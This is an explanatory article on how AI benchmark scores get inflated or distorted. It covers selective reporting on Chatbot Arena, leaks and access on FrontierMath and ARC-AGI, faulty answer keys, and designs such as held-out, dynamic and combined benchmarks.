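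They also ran two live experiments with models from Cohere, the company where several of them work. First they entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Then they entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies must be luck. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 if these are the usual 95% margins. The full standard error applies because different users test each copy with different prompts. The best of ten identical copies would then score about 17 points above their average, and the best of 27 about 22 points above.

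Luck alone therefore can't produce a gain of 50 or 100 points. If the simulated scores were about as precise as the live ones, only about 8 points of a 50-point gain would come from luck. The rest would come from versions that Arena voters really prefer. Private testing would then have helped companies find out which of their models best suited this audience, rather than giving them a false score.

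When the paper came out, the organisers publicly objected that they publish a score only for the model a company releases, so the company cannot simply report its best private result. They also said the simulation treated real differences between models as an unfair advantage, an objection the calculation above partly supports. But a company that could try 27 versions still had an advantage over a company limited to one, and Singh and colleagues show in another simulation that a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one this way.

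Singh and colleagues have an interest in the result too, which they disclose. Some of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the study began after Cohere staff noticed that users were seeing one of the company's models less often than larger companies' models. The others work at universities and at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, and some of these institutions have also had models on the site.

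### Training on Arena data

Companies with many models on the site also collected more of its users' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable parameters together received 29.7%. One model from OpenAI or Google could appear in up to 34% of a day's contests, whereas the highest daily share for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

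These prompts are useful because users submit some of them again. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, so a developer who has one month's prompts already has some of the next month's test.

To measure the possible gain, the team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in whether Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

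| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues interpret this as a gain specific to the Arena, since the MMLU scores fell slightly. MMLU is a weak control because its questions are multiple-choice, so a model could improve at answering open-ended requests without scoring higher on it. A set of everyday requests from people who don't use the Arena would have been a better control. The experiment shows what a company could gain from the data, but it isn't evidence that any particular company trained on it.

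The organisers also add error by retiring models. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in contests, but the official list of retired models had only 47. A retired model's score reflects only the prompts used while it was active. In a simulation with four models where the prompts shifted from one type of task to another, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking of the others.

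### Llama 4

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its Arena result came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model people could download. Arena's organisers said Meta should have made this clearer and that they would update their rules.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, and he was leaving on bad terms to start a company with a rival approach. His remark supports what outsiders had already noticed about the Arena entry, but it doesn't show how far the practice went.

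Choosing a different version of a model for each benchmark inflates scores more than choosing one version for all of them. Suppose a company has five equally good versions and eight benchmarks, and the scores differ only by luck. If it picks the best version for each benchmark, each score is on average 1.16 standard deviations too high. If it picks the version with the best average over all eight, the luck partly cancels out, and each score is on average 0.41 standard deviations too high. In the first case, the published results may also show a combination of strengths that no single version has.

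### Disclosure, fixed settings and preregistration

The most direct remedy is to publish every run. The average of ten runs of the same set-up has no upward bias and varies only about a third as much as a single run. If the runs used different prompts, readers can see from the spread how much the prompt matters, which is why Kostiuk and Enevoldsen recommend that benchmarks report results for several prompts.

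Outsiders usually can't check whether a company has published all its runs, but a leaderboard that hosts the tests can. Singh and colleagues propose that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. The limit alone would not be enough, because the best of three equally good versions still gains 0.85 standard deviations on average by chance.

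Fixed settings remove most of the choices. Epoch AI reports that all current DeepSWE entries run in the same harness, with four full runs of each configuration. This prevents a company from tuning the harness to the test, but one harness does not suit all models equally, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show. Publishing a labelled best-effort score next to the common-harness score addresses this, but requires more testing.

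Researchers who use language models to analyse data can adjust their prompts until the output fits a hypothesis. Kosch and Feger (2025) warn against this in *Prompt-Hacking* and say it can happen subconsciously. They recommend keeping a record of every prompt tried and using *preregistration*, which means committing to a method before the data exist.

Thomas and colleagues point out that ordinary preregistration offers little protection when the model is already available, because a researcher can test methods privately and then register the one that worked best. Repeating the published analysis would not expose this private testing, since the same prompt on the same model may well give the same answer. Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers register the full method and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

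They tried this on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which should be none. The other was how often people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days, which should be half the time. They tested 11 set-ups, varying the prompt and other settings, on 20 models. When a set-up produced a false result on one model, the false result disappeared on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diets. In a preregistered trial, six of seven false results disappeared on the next model.

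The diet result is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers counted a false result whenever a model picked the second day in at least 53 of 100 cases, which a model guessing at random would do about 31% of the time. A purely lucky result would therefore disappear about 69% of the time. This still supports fresh testing as a way to catch lucky results, but it provides little evidence about whether a deliberately slanted prompt would also stop working.

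A developer could use its old model to choose the prompts, harness, number of runs and list of benchmarks for evaluating its new one, and publish that plan before it finishes training the new model. If the plan turns out to suit the new model badly, the developer can publish a second score with better settings and explain why it changed them. Readers would then see both scores and know which one came from the original plan.

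Statisticians also correct for the number of comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by that number. With ten comparisons, the threshold for each is 0.5%, so a lead must be at least 2.81 standard errors instead of 1.96. The benchmark then needs about 70% more questions to detect the same gap reliably. For a one-point gap near 95%, that raises the earlier estimate for a paired comparison from 3,400 questions to about 5,800, far more than most saturated benchmarks have.

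The correction is stricter than necessary when the runs are very similar, and it works only if the developer reveals how many comparisons it made. It also corrects only for luck. If one model had weeks of harness tuning and its rival had none, the gap between them can pass any significance test and still be mostly due to the tuning.

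## Held-out and freshly written tests

Many ways to inflate a score require the developer to have the questions, or to see many scores on them, before publishing a result. A *held-out test* is meant to prevent this. Its makers keep the questions from developers, or write them after the model's training has ended.

### A secret set with an outside tester

In the simplest design, an independent organisation keeps a fixed set of questions secret and runs every model on them itself. Epoch AI does this with FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days. The model may reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, which Epoch AI checks against the key. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the first version has 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. Epoch AI published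 12 of the 350 as examples.

Secrecy keeps the questions and answers out of ordinary training data, and an outside tester chooses the prompt and harness instead of the developer. But the mathematics behind the problems may already be public. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. A developer could also submit many versions of its model and announce only the best score, unless the tester limits the number of tests or publishes every result.

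### ARC-AGI's three test sets

Each puzzle in the first two versions of ARC-AGI shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. eWeek lists three evaluation sets for ARC-AGI-2, with 120 puzzles each. Anyone can use the public set. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, tests commercial models on the semi-private set. It keeps the private set for its prize contest and gives only a few trusted parties access to it.

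Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the 2025 contest attracted 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. The contest ran on Kaggle, where prizes usually depend on scores that teams don't see while competing. The standings during the contest used the semi-private set, while ARC Prize awarded the prizes according to scores on the private set. Teams also had to share their solutions before they saw their final scores.

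For commercial models, ARC Prize commits to publishing results within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of testing if the model is already out. Sponsors cannot delay or edit the results. These rules make selective reporting harder, but the company still chooses which version to submit. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, and 88% at an estimated cost of $20,000 per puzzle. One of the versions that OpenAI later released, o3-medium, scored 53%. So although the preview was tested on hidden puzzles, its scores did not show how well the released product performed.

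### Questions newer than the model

Testers can also use questions written after the developer collected the training data. LiveCodeBench takes problems from programming contests and records their dates, so a tester can select only those that appeared after a model's training data ends. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions. Each year's new mathematics competitions are another source.

NLP News reports that GPT models did much better on programming problems published before their training cutoff than on later ones. Memorisation is a likely reason, although the later problems may also have been harder.

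A question written after a model's training data ends may still end up in the data that developers collect for the next model. Contest organisers usually publish solutions soon after the contest, so a model with internet access may find them even if its training data ended earlier. Outsiders also have to trust the developer about when that data ends. Competitions also have few problems. The American contest AIME has 30 a year, so a score of 90% has a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. A harder set of problems the next year could also look like a decline in ability.

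Companies can still choose whether to take part in tests that use new questions. In the First Proof project, mathematicians tested AI systems on problems from research. Scientific American reports that in the February pilot, companies' opaque internal efforts did far better than their public models. The next round had stricter rules, and only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to them. At least one AI system answered six or seven of the ten problems essentially correctly.

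### Retesting once with matched questions

One-off retests, such as GSM1k and the new ImageNet images, evaluate models that are already public, so developers have had no chance to tune them to the new questions and cannot choose which results to publish. A retest works best the first time, because one that researchers keep using becomes an ordinary benchmark.

| Design | Memorised questions | Repeated feedback | Selective reporting |
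|---|---|---|---|
| Secret set, outside tester | Blocked unless the questions leak | Blocked only if the tester limits attempts | Blocked only if the tester publishes every result |
| Public, semi-private and private sets | Blocked best on the private set | Blocked if the private set is used only at the end | Blocked for final contest scores, partly for commercial models |
| Questions newer than the model | Blocked until the next model's training | Blocked if each batch is used once | Open |
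| One-off matched retest | Blocked at first | Blocked at first | Developers cannot select, but the researchers still could |

### Practice on similar questions

None of these designs stops a developer from training a model on similar questions. Chollet and colleagues found a sign of such training when they tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize presents each puzzle to a model as a grid of numbers, without mentioning colours. The model's written reasoning nevertheless matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

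Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC material is well represented in the model's training data. That material could all have come from public puzzles, so the colours are not evidence that the hidden puzzles leaked. But the two sets are so alike that practice on one can help with the other. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether the model's exposure to ARC material was intentional or how many points it added.

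Designers of a hidden test set must choose how closely its questions match the public ones. A close match makes the two scores easy to compare, but practice on the public questions carries over. Practice helps less if the questions are deliberately different, but then a lower score on the hidden set may only mean that it is harder.

### Leaks during testing

A commercial model usually runs on computers its developer controls, so the tester has to send the questions there. ARC Prize calls its question set "semi-private" for this reason. It requires companies to agree not to keep the data, turns off web search, and plans to release a new version of the benchmark about once a year, but acknowledges that some questions may still leak.

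If a model is free to download, a tester can run it without using the developer's computers. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath through another company, Fireworks, to protect the problems. Wherever the model runs, the tester sends only the questions and keeps the answer key, but a developer that saved the questions could still pay experts to solve them.

ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. Developers can practise on the public puzzles, so overfitting should raise public scores more than semi-private ones. If the gap narrows over time, the semi-private puzzles may be leaking. But the gap also narrows when a model approaches 100% on both sets, so a narrower gap is hard to interpret on a saturated benchmark.

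In an early comparison on ARC-AGI-1, the gap between public and semi-private scores varied widely between systems. In ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, icecuber, a program that won a 2020 contest, scored 39% on the public set but only 17% on the semi-private one. Claude 3.5 scored 21% and 14%, while a system by Ryan Greenblatt scored 42% and 43%. If the semi-private puzzles were just harder, all three scores should have fallen, so icecuber was probably fitted more closely to the public puzzles.

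ARC Prize says the public puzzles are easier than the semi-private ones in ARC-AGI-1, about equally hard in ARC-AGI-2, and harder in ARC-AGI-3. It accepts a new score from an outside entrant only if the public and semi-private results are within 10 points of each other for ARC-AGI-1, 3 points for ARC-AGI-2, or 15 points for ARC-AGI-3.

The 3-point limit looks too strict for sets of 120 puzzles. For a system that solves half of them, the standard error of the difference between its scores on the two sets is √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/120), or 6.5 points. If the puzzles were independent random draws, a system with no overfitting would exceed the limit nearly two times in three. Matching the sets puzzle by puzzle would reduce this variation, but the match would have to be very close for 3 points to be a reasonable limit.

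### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

A company that pays for a private test may still have access to it. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, and it had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a planned hold-out set. Epoch AI explained the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* after contributors and others raised concerns in January 2025. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about it.

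In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI called its inconsistent communication a mistake and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the material in training. Even if OpenAI kept that promise, it could have tested many versions of a model on the problems and released the one with the best score. There is no public evidence that it did this, but outsiders would have had no way to check.

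The hold-out set was meant to allow an independent check, but Epoch AI was still preparing it in January 2025, after OpenAI had announced o3. By the time Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI had all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3, but solutions to only 237 of them. OpenAI also had 28 of the 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI held out the other 20 entirely.

ARC Prize also accepts money from AI companies. Its policy gives sponsors no privileged access to the semi-private or private puzzles, so it avoids the particular problem FrontierMath had.

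### Reading a ten-point gap

The hold-out set provides a way to test whether OpenAI's access inflated its scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the 237 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the other 53. These percentages correspond to 123 and 22 problems, which gives

gap = 51.9 − 41.5 = 10.4 points

standard error = √(0.519 × 0.481/237 + 0.415 × 0.585/53) = 7.5 points

The gap is about 1.4 standard errors, with a 95% interval from −4 to 25 points. Epoch AI notes that the difference is not statistically significant. The access may still have mattered, because the data are also compatible with an inflation of 20 points.

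The small hold-out set accounts for about four-fifths of the variance in the difference between the two scores. If the true scores are near 50%, reliably detecting a five-point inflation would take about 1,600 problems in the hold-out set and as many in the rest of the benchmark, far more than FrontierMath has.

On Tier 4, the gap went the other way. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the 28 problems that OpenAI had and 11 of the 20 that it did not. An exact test gives a p-value of about 7%. The usual formula puts the gap at 2.2 standard errors, which would count as significant, but it is unreliable for such small numbers.

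Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 10 of the 20 held-out problems and 5 of the other 28, and concludes that there was no evidence of overfitting. But both results come from the same test, so the second adds little independent evidence. The held-out problems may also be easier for AI models, which could hide some inflation in the score on the other 28.

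A better check would include a model from a company that had access to neither part. If that model also scores ten points higher on the 237 problems than on the 53, the 237 are probably easier. If it scores the same on both, inflation is a more likely explanation for OpenAI's gap. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the difference between the two models' gaps would again have a standard error of about 7.5 points, so this check would still need more problems.

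### Errors in secret questions

Faulty answer keys can also distort these comparisons. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

The GPT-5.4 Pro scores come from the uncorrected version. If the errors were more common in one part than the other, they could have created or hidden a gap. A company with the solutions could also have trained a model to give the wrong answers in the answer key, which its competitors could not have done.

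Outside researchers could not look for these errors, because Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. But making questions public doesn't guarantee that errors will be fixed quickly. MMLU was public for years before researchers estimated how many of its questions were faulty. An outside academic panel reviews ARC Prize's methods, but not every result.

Changes in test conditions can also make scores hard to compare, even when the questions stay the same. In November 2025, Epoch AI began letting models process up to ten times as much text on each FrontierMath problem. It reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models, so older scores may be too low by comparison.

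Cost limits how many secret questions testers can have and how often they can replace them. ARC Prize paid people $115 per 90-minute session to try its ARC-AGI-3 games. It also limits spending on each semi-private test run to $10,000. The host of an Epoch AI podcast mentions benchmarks costing millions of dollars to build.

### Whether secrecy prevents saturation

Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, so they advise benchmark makers not to rely on hidden questions alone to prevent saturation.

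The comparison is weak because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Twenty-nine of the 60 were highly saturated, so if secrecy made no difference, there would be a 6.5% chance that none of the four private ones was. Even that result, the most favourable possible for secrecy, would have missed the usual 5% significance threshold. Akhtar and colleagues compared the saturation index itself, which contains more information than a count, but four benchmarks are still too few to rule out a large effect.

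They also give high saturation scores to two benchmarks with regularly updated questions, 0.99 for LiveBench and 0.77 for LiveCodeBench. The formula for these scores uses the square root of the number of questions. If it uses all 1,000 questions instead, LiveCodeBench's saturation score falls almost to zero, because its first and fifth models are 2.9 standard errors apart. LiveBench's falls only to 0.70, so its top models are still hard to separate. But those models score about 79%, so they may have reached a temporary plateau rather than the benchmark's ceiling.

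When models saturate a test by mastering the skill it measures, their high scores are accurate. Scores can also be inflated on a test that isn't saturated. If one developer trained on leaked answers and its model scored 80% instead of 60%, the benchmark might still separate the other models well. Keeping the questions secret can prevent this inflation, but it can't stop models from mastering the skill. To measure how well secrecy prevents inflation, researchers would have to compare scores on hidden questions with scores on matching public ones, which Akhtar and colleagues did not do.

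FrontierMath's Tier 4 became saturated within months, even though Epoch AI had withheld 20 of its problems from all developers. The best score was 31% in January 2026, and OpenAI has since reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra. The June corrections to the tier may account for part of the rise. But the corrected tier has only 43 problems, so if the 98% covers all of them, the model missed about one. It must then have solved nearly all the held-out problems too, so having the answers to the others could have added very little to its score.

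## Repairing, replacing and retiring saturated benchmarks

Developers usually move on to a harder benchmark once the best models approach 100%, but the last few points can matter a great deal to users. A model that scores 99% makes ten times as many mistakes as one that scores 99.9%. If a job consists of 100 such tasks, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent, the first model completes 37% of its jobs (0.99¹⁰⁰) and the second completes 90% (0.999¹⁰⁰).

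### Cleaning fifteen old benchmarks

Vendrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that developers have little incentive to pursue this kind of reliability. Researchers tend to publish a benchmark while models score below 50% and drop it when scores level off at 90% to 95%, assuming that faulty questions cause most of the remaining failures. To test that assumption, Vendrow and colleagues made *platinum benchmarks*, cleaned-up versions on which a reliable model should score 100%.

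They took questions from 15 benchmarks, most of them easy for current models, in mathematics, logic, reading, common sense and image understanding. The cleaning had three steps:

1. Several leading models answered every question.
2. People inspected each question that at least one model got wrong.
3. They corrected the key if only the key was wrong, and removed the question if it was contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete.

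This left 3,000 of the 3,662 questions. More than half of the removed questions came from one image benchmark, but the team also removed 26 of 300 GSM8K problems. One of these had ten stalls of cows in its setup but "each of the twenty stalls" in its question.

The team then tested 24 models, the newest from January 2025. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so most of the apparent failures were due to faults in the benchmark. On GSM8K, the average fell from 10.1 to 5.2. But on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, it fell only from 16.6 to 15.0, so nearly all of those failures were real. OpenAI's o1, the most reliable model, made no mistakes on ten of the 15 benchmarks.

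Some of the real failures had a pattern. When asked how many six-seat buses 4,422 students needed, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated 737, then rounded up to 738 as if there had been a remainder. When the team wrote more problems of this type with prime numbers as answers, the model made the same mistake 20% of the time. A single failure on a nearly saturated benchmark can therefore reveal a weakness that affects a whole class of tasks.

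The cleaning misses a faulty question if every model gives the expected answer. People also make new mistakes when they correct old ones. The team's set shared 100 questions with MMLU-Redux, and the answers differed on one, where an MMLU-Redux expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

The cleaned tests are also too small to show very high reliability. A model that fails 1% of school-maths problems would get all 274 cleaned GSM8K problems right about 6% of the time. A model would have to answer about 3,000 questions without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that it fails fewer than 1 in 1,000.

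### Measuring rare failures

Newer models would probably make fewer of these errors. For example, GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 100% on the 2025 AIME. But that contest has only 30 problems, so a model that fails nearly 10% of similar problems could still get a perfect score.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured rare failures with fewer questions than random sampling needs. They replaced the names and numbers in GSM8K problems with blanks, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error a tenth that size would take about ten million randomly chosen questions. They instead tested a small sample, noted which values appeared in the failures, and tested those values more often in the next round. In the final estimate, they gave each failure less weight the more they had oversampled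 it, so that all versions still counted equally.

This works because failures cluster. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, involved the fraction 2/7. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer answers than random sampling.

All three models scored above 99.9%, but their failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061%. The models were all small, and these rates are for the most common of 16 answers, not a single answer. Real users don't choose numbers at random, so the rates can be used to compare models on one type of problem but not to predict how often they would fail in practice.

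### When repair beats replacement

Repair is the better choice when the capability still matters to users, people can fix the faults, and models still fail some of the sound questions. It can also be much cheaper than writing a new test. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* describes a repair of a benchmark with 4,917 items. A panel of models ranked the items by how strongly the models' answers conflicted with the answer key, and experts reviewed only the most suspicious items, following a rule fixed in advance. Organisers who kept models' old answers can also rescore them on the repaired benchmark and preserve the trend in scores.

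When experts correct a benchmark's answer key, they can also expose memorisation. A model that has memorised the original key will keep giving the old answers, so its score on the corrected items should fall.

Replacement makes more sense when the leading models pass everything in the cleaned version, or when the test's format is too unlike real work. Replacing a benchmark doesn't necessarily remove its errors, though. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mistakes from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro in later benchmarks built from them, sometimes copied into many variants of the same question.

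### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known replacement for exam-style benchmarks such as MMLU. It contains 2,500 difficult questions written by experts in many subjects. The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, accepted only questions that leading models of the time had failed.

Keeping only the questions that models fail makes a test harder, but it also keeps a disproportionate number of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose 5% of the submitted questions have a wrong key, which no model matches, and models correctly answer 70% of the sound ones. Of every 100 submissions, 28.5 sound questions and 5 faulty ones remain, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 15%.

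Reviewers could have caught such errors, but they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research organisation FutureHouse judged about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers wrong or misleading and released a smaller, vetted set. The benchmark's makers then ran their own check and found an error rate of 18%.

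Physics benchmarks have similar problems. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions from six benchmarks, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows scores on three of the six before and after corrections.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
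| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

On PHYBench, most of the apparent failures came from the automatic grader. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. GPT-5.6 Sol originally scored 20 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the two were level after the corrections.

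GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose because the audit removed questions. The model got the equivalent of about 96 questions right before the audit and 91 after it. Removing unanswerable questions is legitimate, but the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. Any faulty questions that it passed are still in the test. If these made up a tenth of its passes, the corrected score would be about two points too high. The selection also favours GPT-5.6 Sol over its rivals, because nobody reviewed their failures separately. Its lead over Fable 5 grew from 0.3 points to 3.0. A fairer audit would choose questions from several models' failures and add a random sample of the questions that every model passed.

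CritPt's official answers are secret, so a team of physicists (Ansari and colleagues) worked out their own. Graded against those answers, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 problems the team reviewed, even before they reworded any. The official grading may be too strict, or the two answer keys may differ, but the team could not compare the keys.

These tests appear much closer to saturation on their corrected scores than on their published ones. Harder tests can quickly stop being useful, as SWE-Bench Pro did, and writing new ones is becoming more difficult. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that many people can write easy or medium questions, but few can write one that a leading model will fail and whose answer others can verify.

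### Paid projects and human graders

Another approach is to give models real work and have people judge the results. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, consists of 240 freelance projects that clients paid professionals to complete. An AI's score is the share of projects on which graders judge its work at least as good as the professional's.

At first, the best AI agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3%, or 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2. Scale Labs lists 21.25% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.83% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference of one project. Fable 5.2's lead over both is far larger than chance would explain.

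The index can still measure progress, but perhaps not for long. If the odds of success keep growing as fast as they did between October 2025 and November 2026, the best score will pass 90% in about ten months. This forecast is weak because it rests on two data points, but it is still a good reason to start preparing a successor now.

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, covers office work in 44 occupations. Experienced professionals write tasks based on their own jobs. Other professionals then compare the AI's result with a human's without knowing which is which. A model that is as good as the professional wins half the time, and a better model can win more often. Once a model wins nearly every time, graders have to compare models with each other instead.

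Human grading avoids the problem of rigid answer keys, but it is expensive. If three people each spend an hour grading each of 240 projects, at $100 an hour, testing one model once costs $72,000. Each repeat run, which would reduce the measurement error, costs another $72,000. But the expense also makes a developer less likely to try a hundred settings and publish the best result.

Suitable graders may also be hard to find. Ansari and colleagues had dozens of physicists but reviewed only 56 of CritPt's 70 problems because they lacked people with the right expertise for the other 14.

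### Dynamic benchmarks

Organisers can also keep a benchmark difficult by continually adding questions that current models fail. *Dynabench* (2021) introduced a website for such *dynamic benchmarks*. People write questions that the best current model gets wrong, developers use them to train and test better models, and the process repeats. Similarly, when OpenAI's standard safety tests became relatively saturated, it built harder ones from cases that its models had handled badly. It warns that error rates on these tests do not represent those in ordinary use.

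Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied whether models keep improving when developers train them on such questions. They assume that developers can always train a model that fails at most a small share ε of whatever data they have, and that people can find all of its failures. With ε = 1%, the first three rounds work as follows:

1. The first model fails 1% of all cases.
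2. People collect those failures and mix them half and half with the original data. The second model fails at most 1% of this mixture, and therefore at most 2% of either half. Both models fail together on at most 2% of 1%, or 0.02% of all cases.
3. The third dataset is one-third original data, one-third failures of the first model and one-third failures of the second. The third model fails at most 3% of any part. It therefore shares at most 0.03% of all cases with the first model's failures and 0.06% with the second's.
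4. The three models vote. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them fail, which happens on at most 0.02% + 0.03% + 0.06%, or 0.11% of cases.

Three rounds therefore reduce the error from ε to roughly ε², ignoring a constant factor. Further rounds may not help. After 100 rounds, each batch of old failures makes up only about 1% of the data, so a new model can fail an entire batch again and still meet the 1% limit. Shirali and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the error never falls below ε²/8, however many rounds are run. The error also levelled off above zero in their simulations with CIFAR-10 images and sentence pairs, although a perfect solution existed. A more complicated design can reduce the error to roughly ε³, but needs nine rounds of collection.

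Wrong labels make the problem worse. No model can learn random labels, so people keep finding "failures" among them, and these cases eventually make up a substantial part of the dataset. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found a similar effect in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models tend to get wrong. For the five most accurate models, 42% to 48% of errors were on images that checks had flagged as mislabelled.

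The proof concerns training, so it doesn't rule out using new questions just to rank models. But the ranking can be unfair if the questions all come from one model's failures. Suppose two models are equally good but make different mistakes. The first would score 0% on a test built from its own failures, while the second would answer many of the questions correctly.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

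A new benchmark is an improvement only if it measures the right thing. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

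The review makes eight recommendations to benchmark makers:

- Define the capability and say what the definition leaves out.
- Separate it from other skills, such as following a strict answer format.
- Choose tasks that represent the whole range of the capability.
- Explain the limitations of any reused data.
- Check for contamination and keep some questions back.
- Report uncertainty and justify the number of questions.
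- Analyse the errors that models make.
- Give evidence that the test measures the capability.

The third recommendation would have helped with the AIME. Students may not use calculators in that contest, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve problems with larger numbers.

The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out benchmarks that companies released on their own. Its judgements are also somewhat subjective. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

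### Combined indices

A combined index lets its makers replace saturated benchmarks and still report one overall score. The 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' nine-benchmark index, for example, leaves out GPQA Diamond.

Averaging reduces chance error. If nine equally weighted scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of 3 points, their average has a standard error of 1 point. But averaging doesn't remove an error that affects all nine scores in the same direction, such as one caused by a harness that suits one company's models.

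An average can also hide large differences. A model that scores 90% on programming and 30% on medicine has the same average as one that scores 60% on both, but a hospital and a software company should not treat the two models as equals. Saturated benchmarks make real differences look smaller. If three of the nine benchmarks are saturated and one model leads by 9 points on each of the other six, its lead in the index is 6 points.

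The choice of benchmarks can also change rankings, as it did when Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its separate index for coding agents.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* compares 53 models, and its results help show when an average of benchmark scores is meaningful. Model rankings on two reasoning benchmarks were often no more alike than rankings on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, so an average of such tests measures general ability fairly well. Safety benchmarks often ranked models differently even when they were supposed to measure the same thing. BBQ, a social bias test, ranked models more like a reasoning test than like other bias tests. An average safety score would therefore be hard to interpret.

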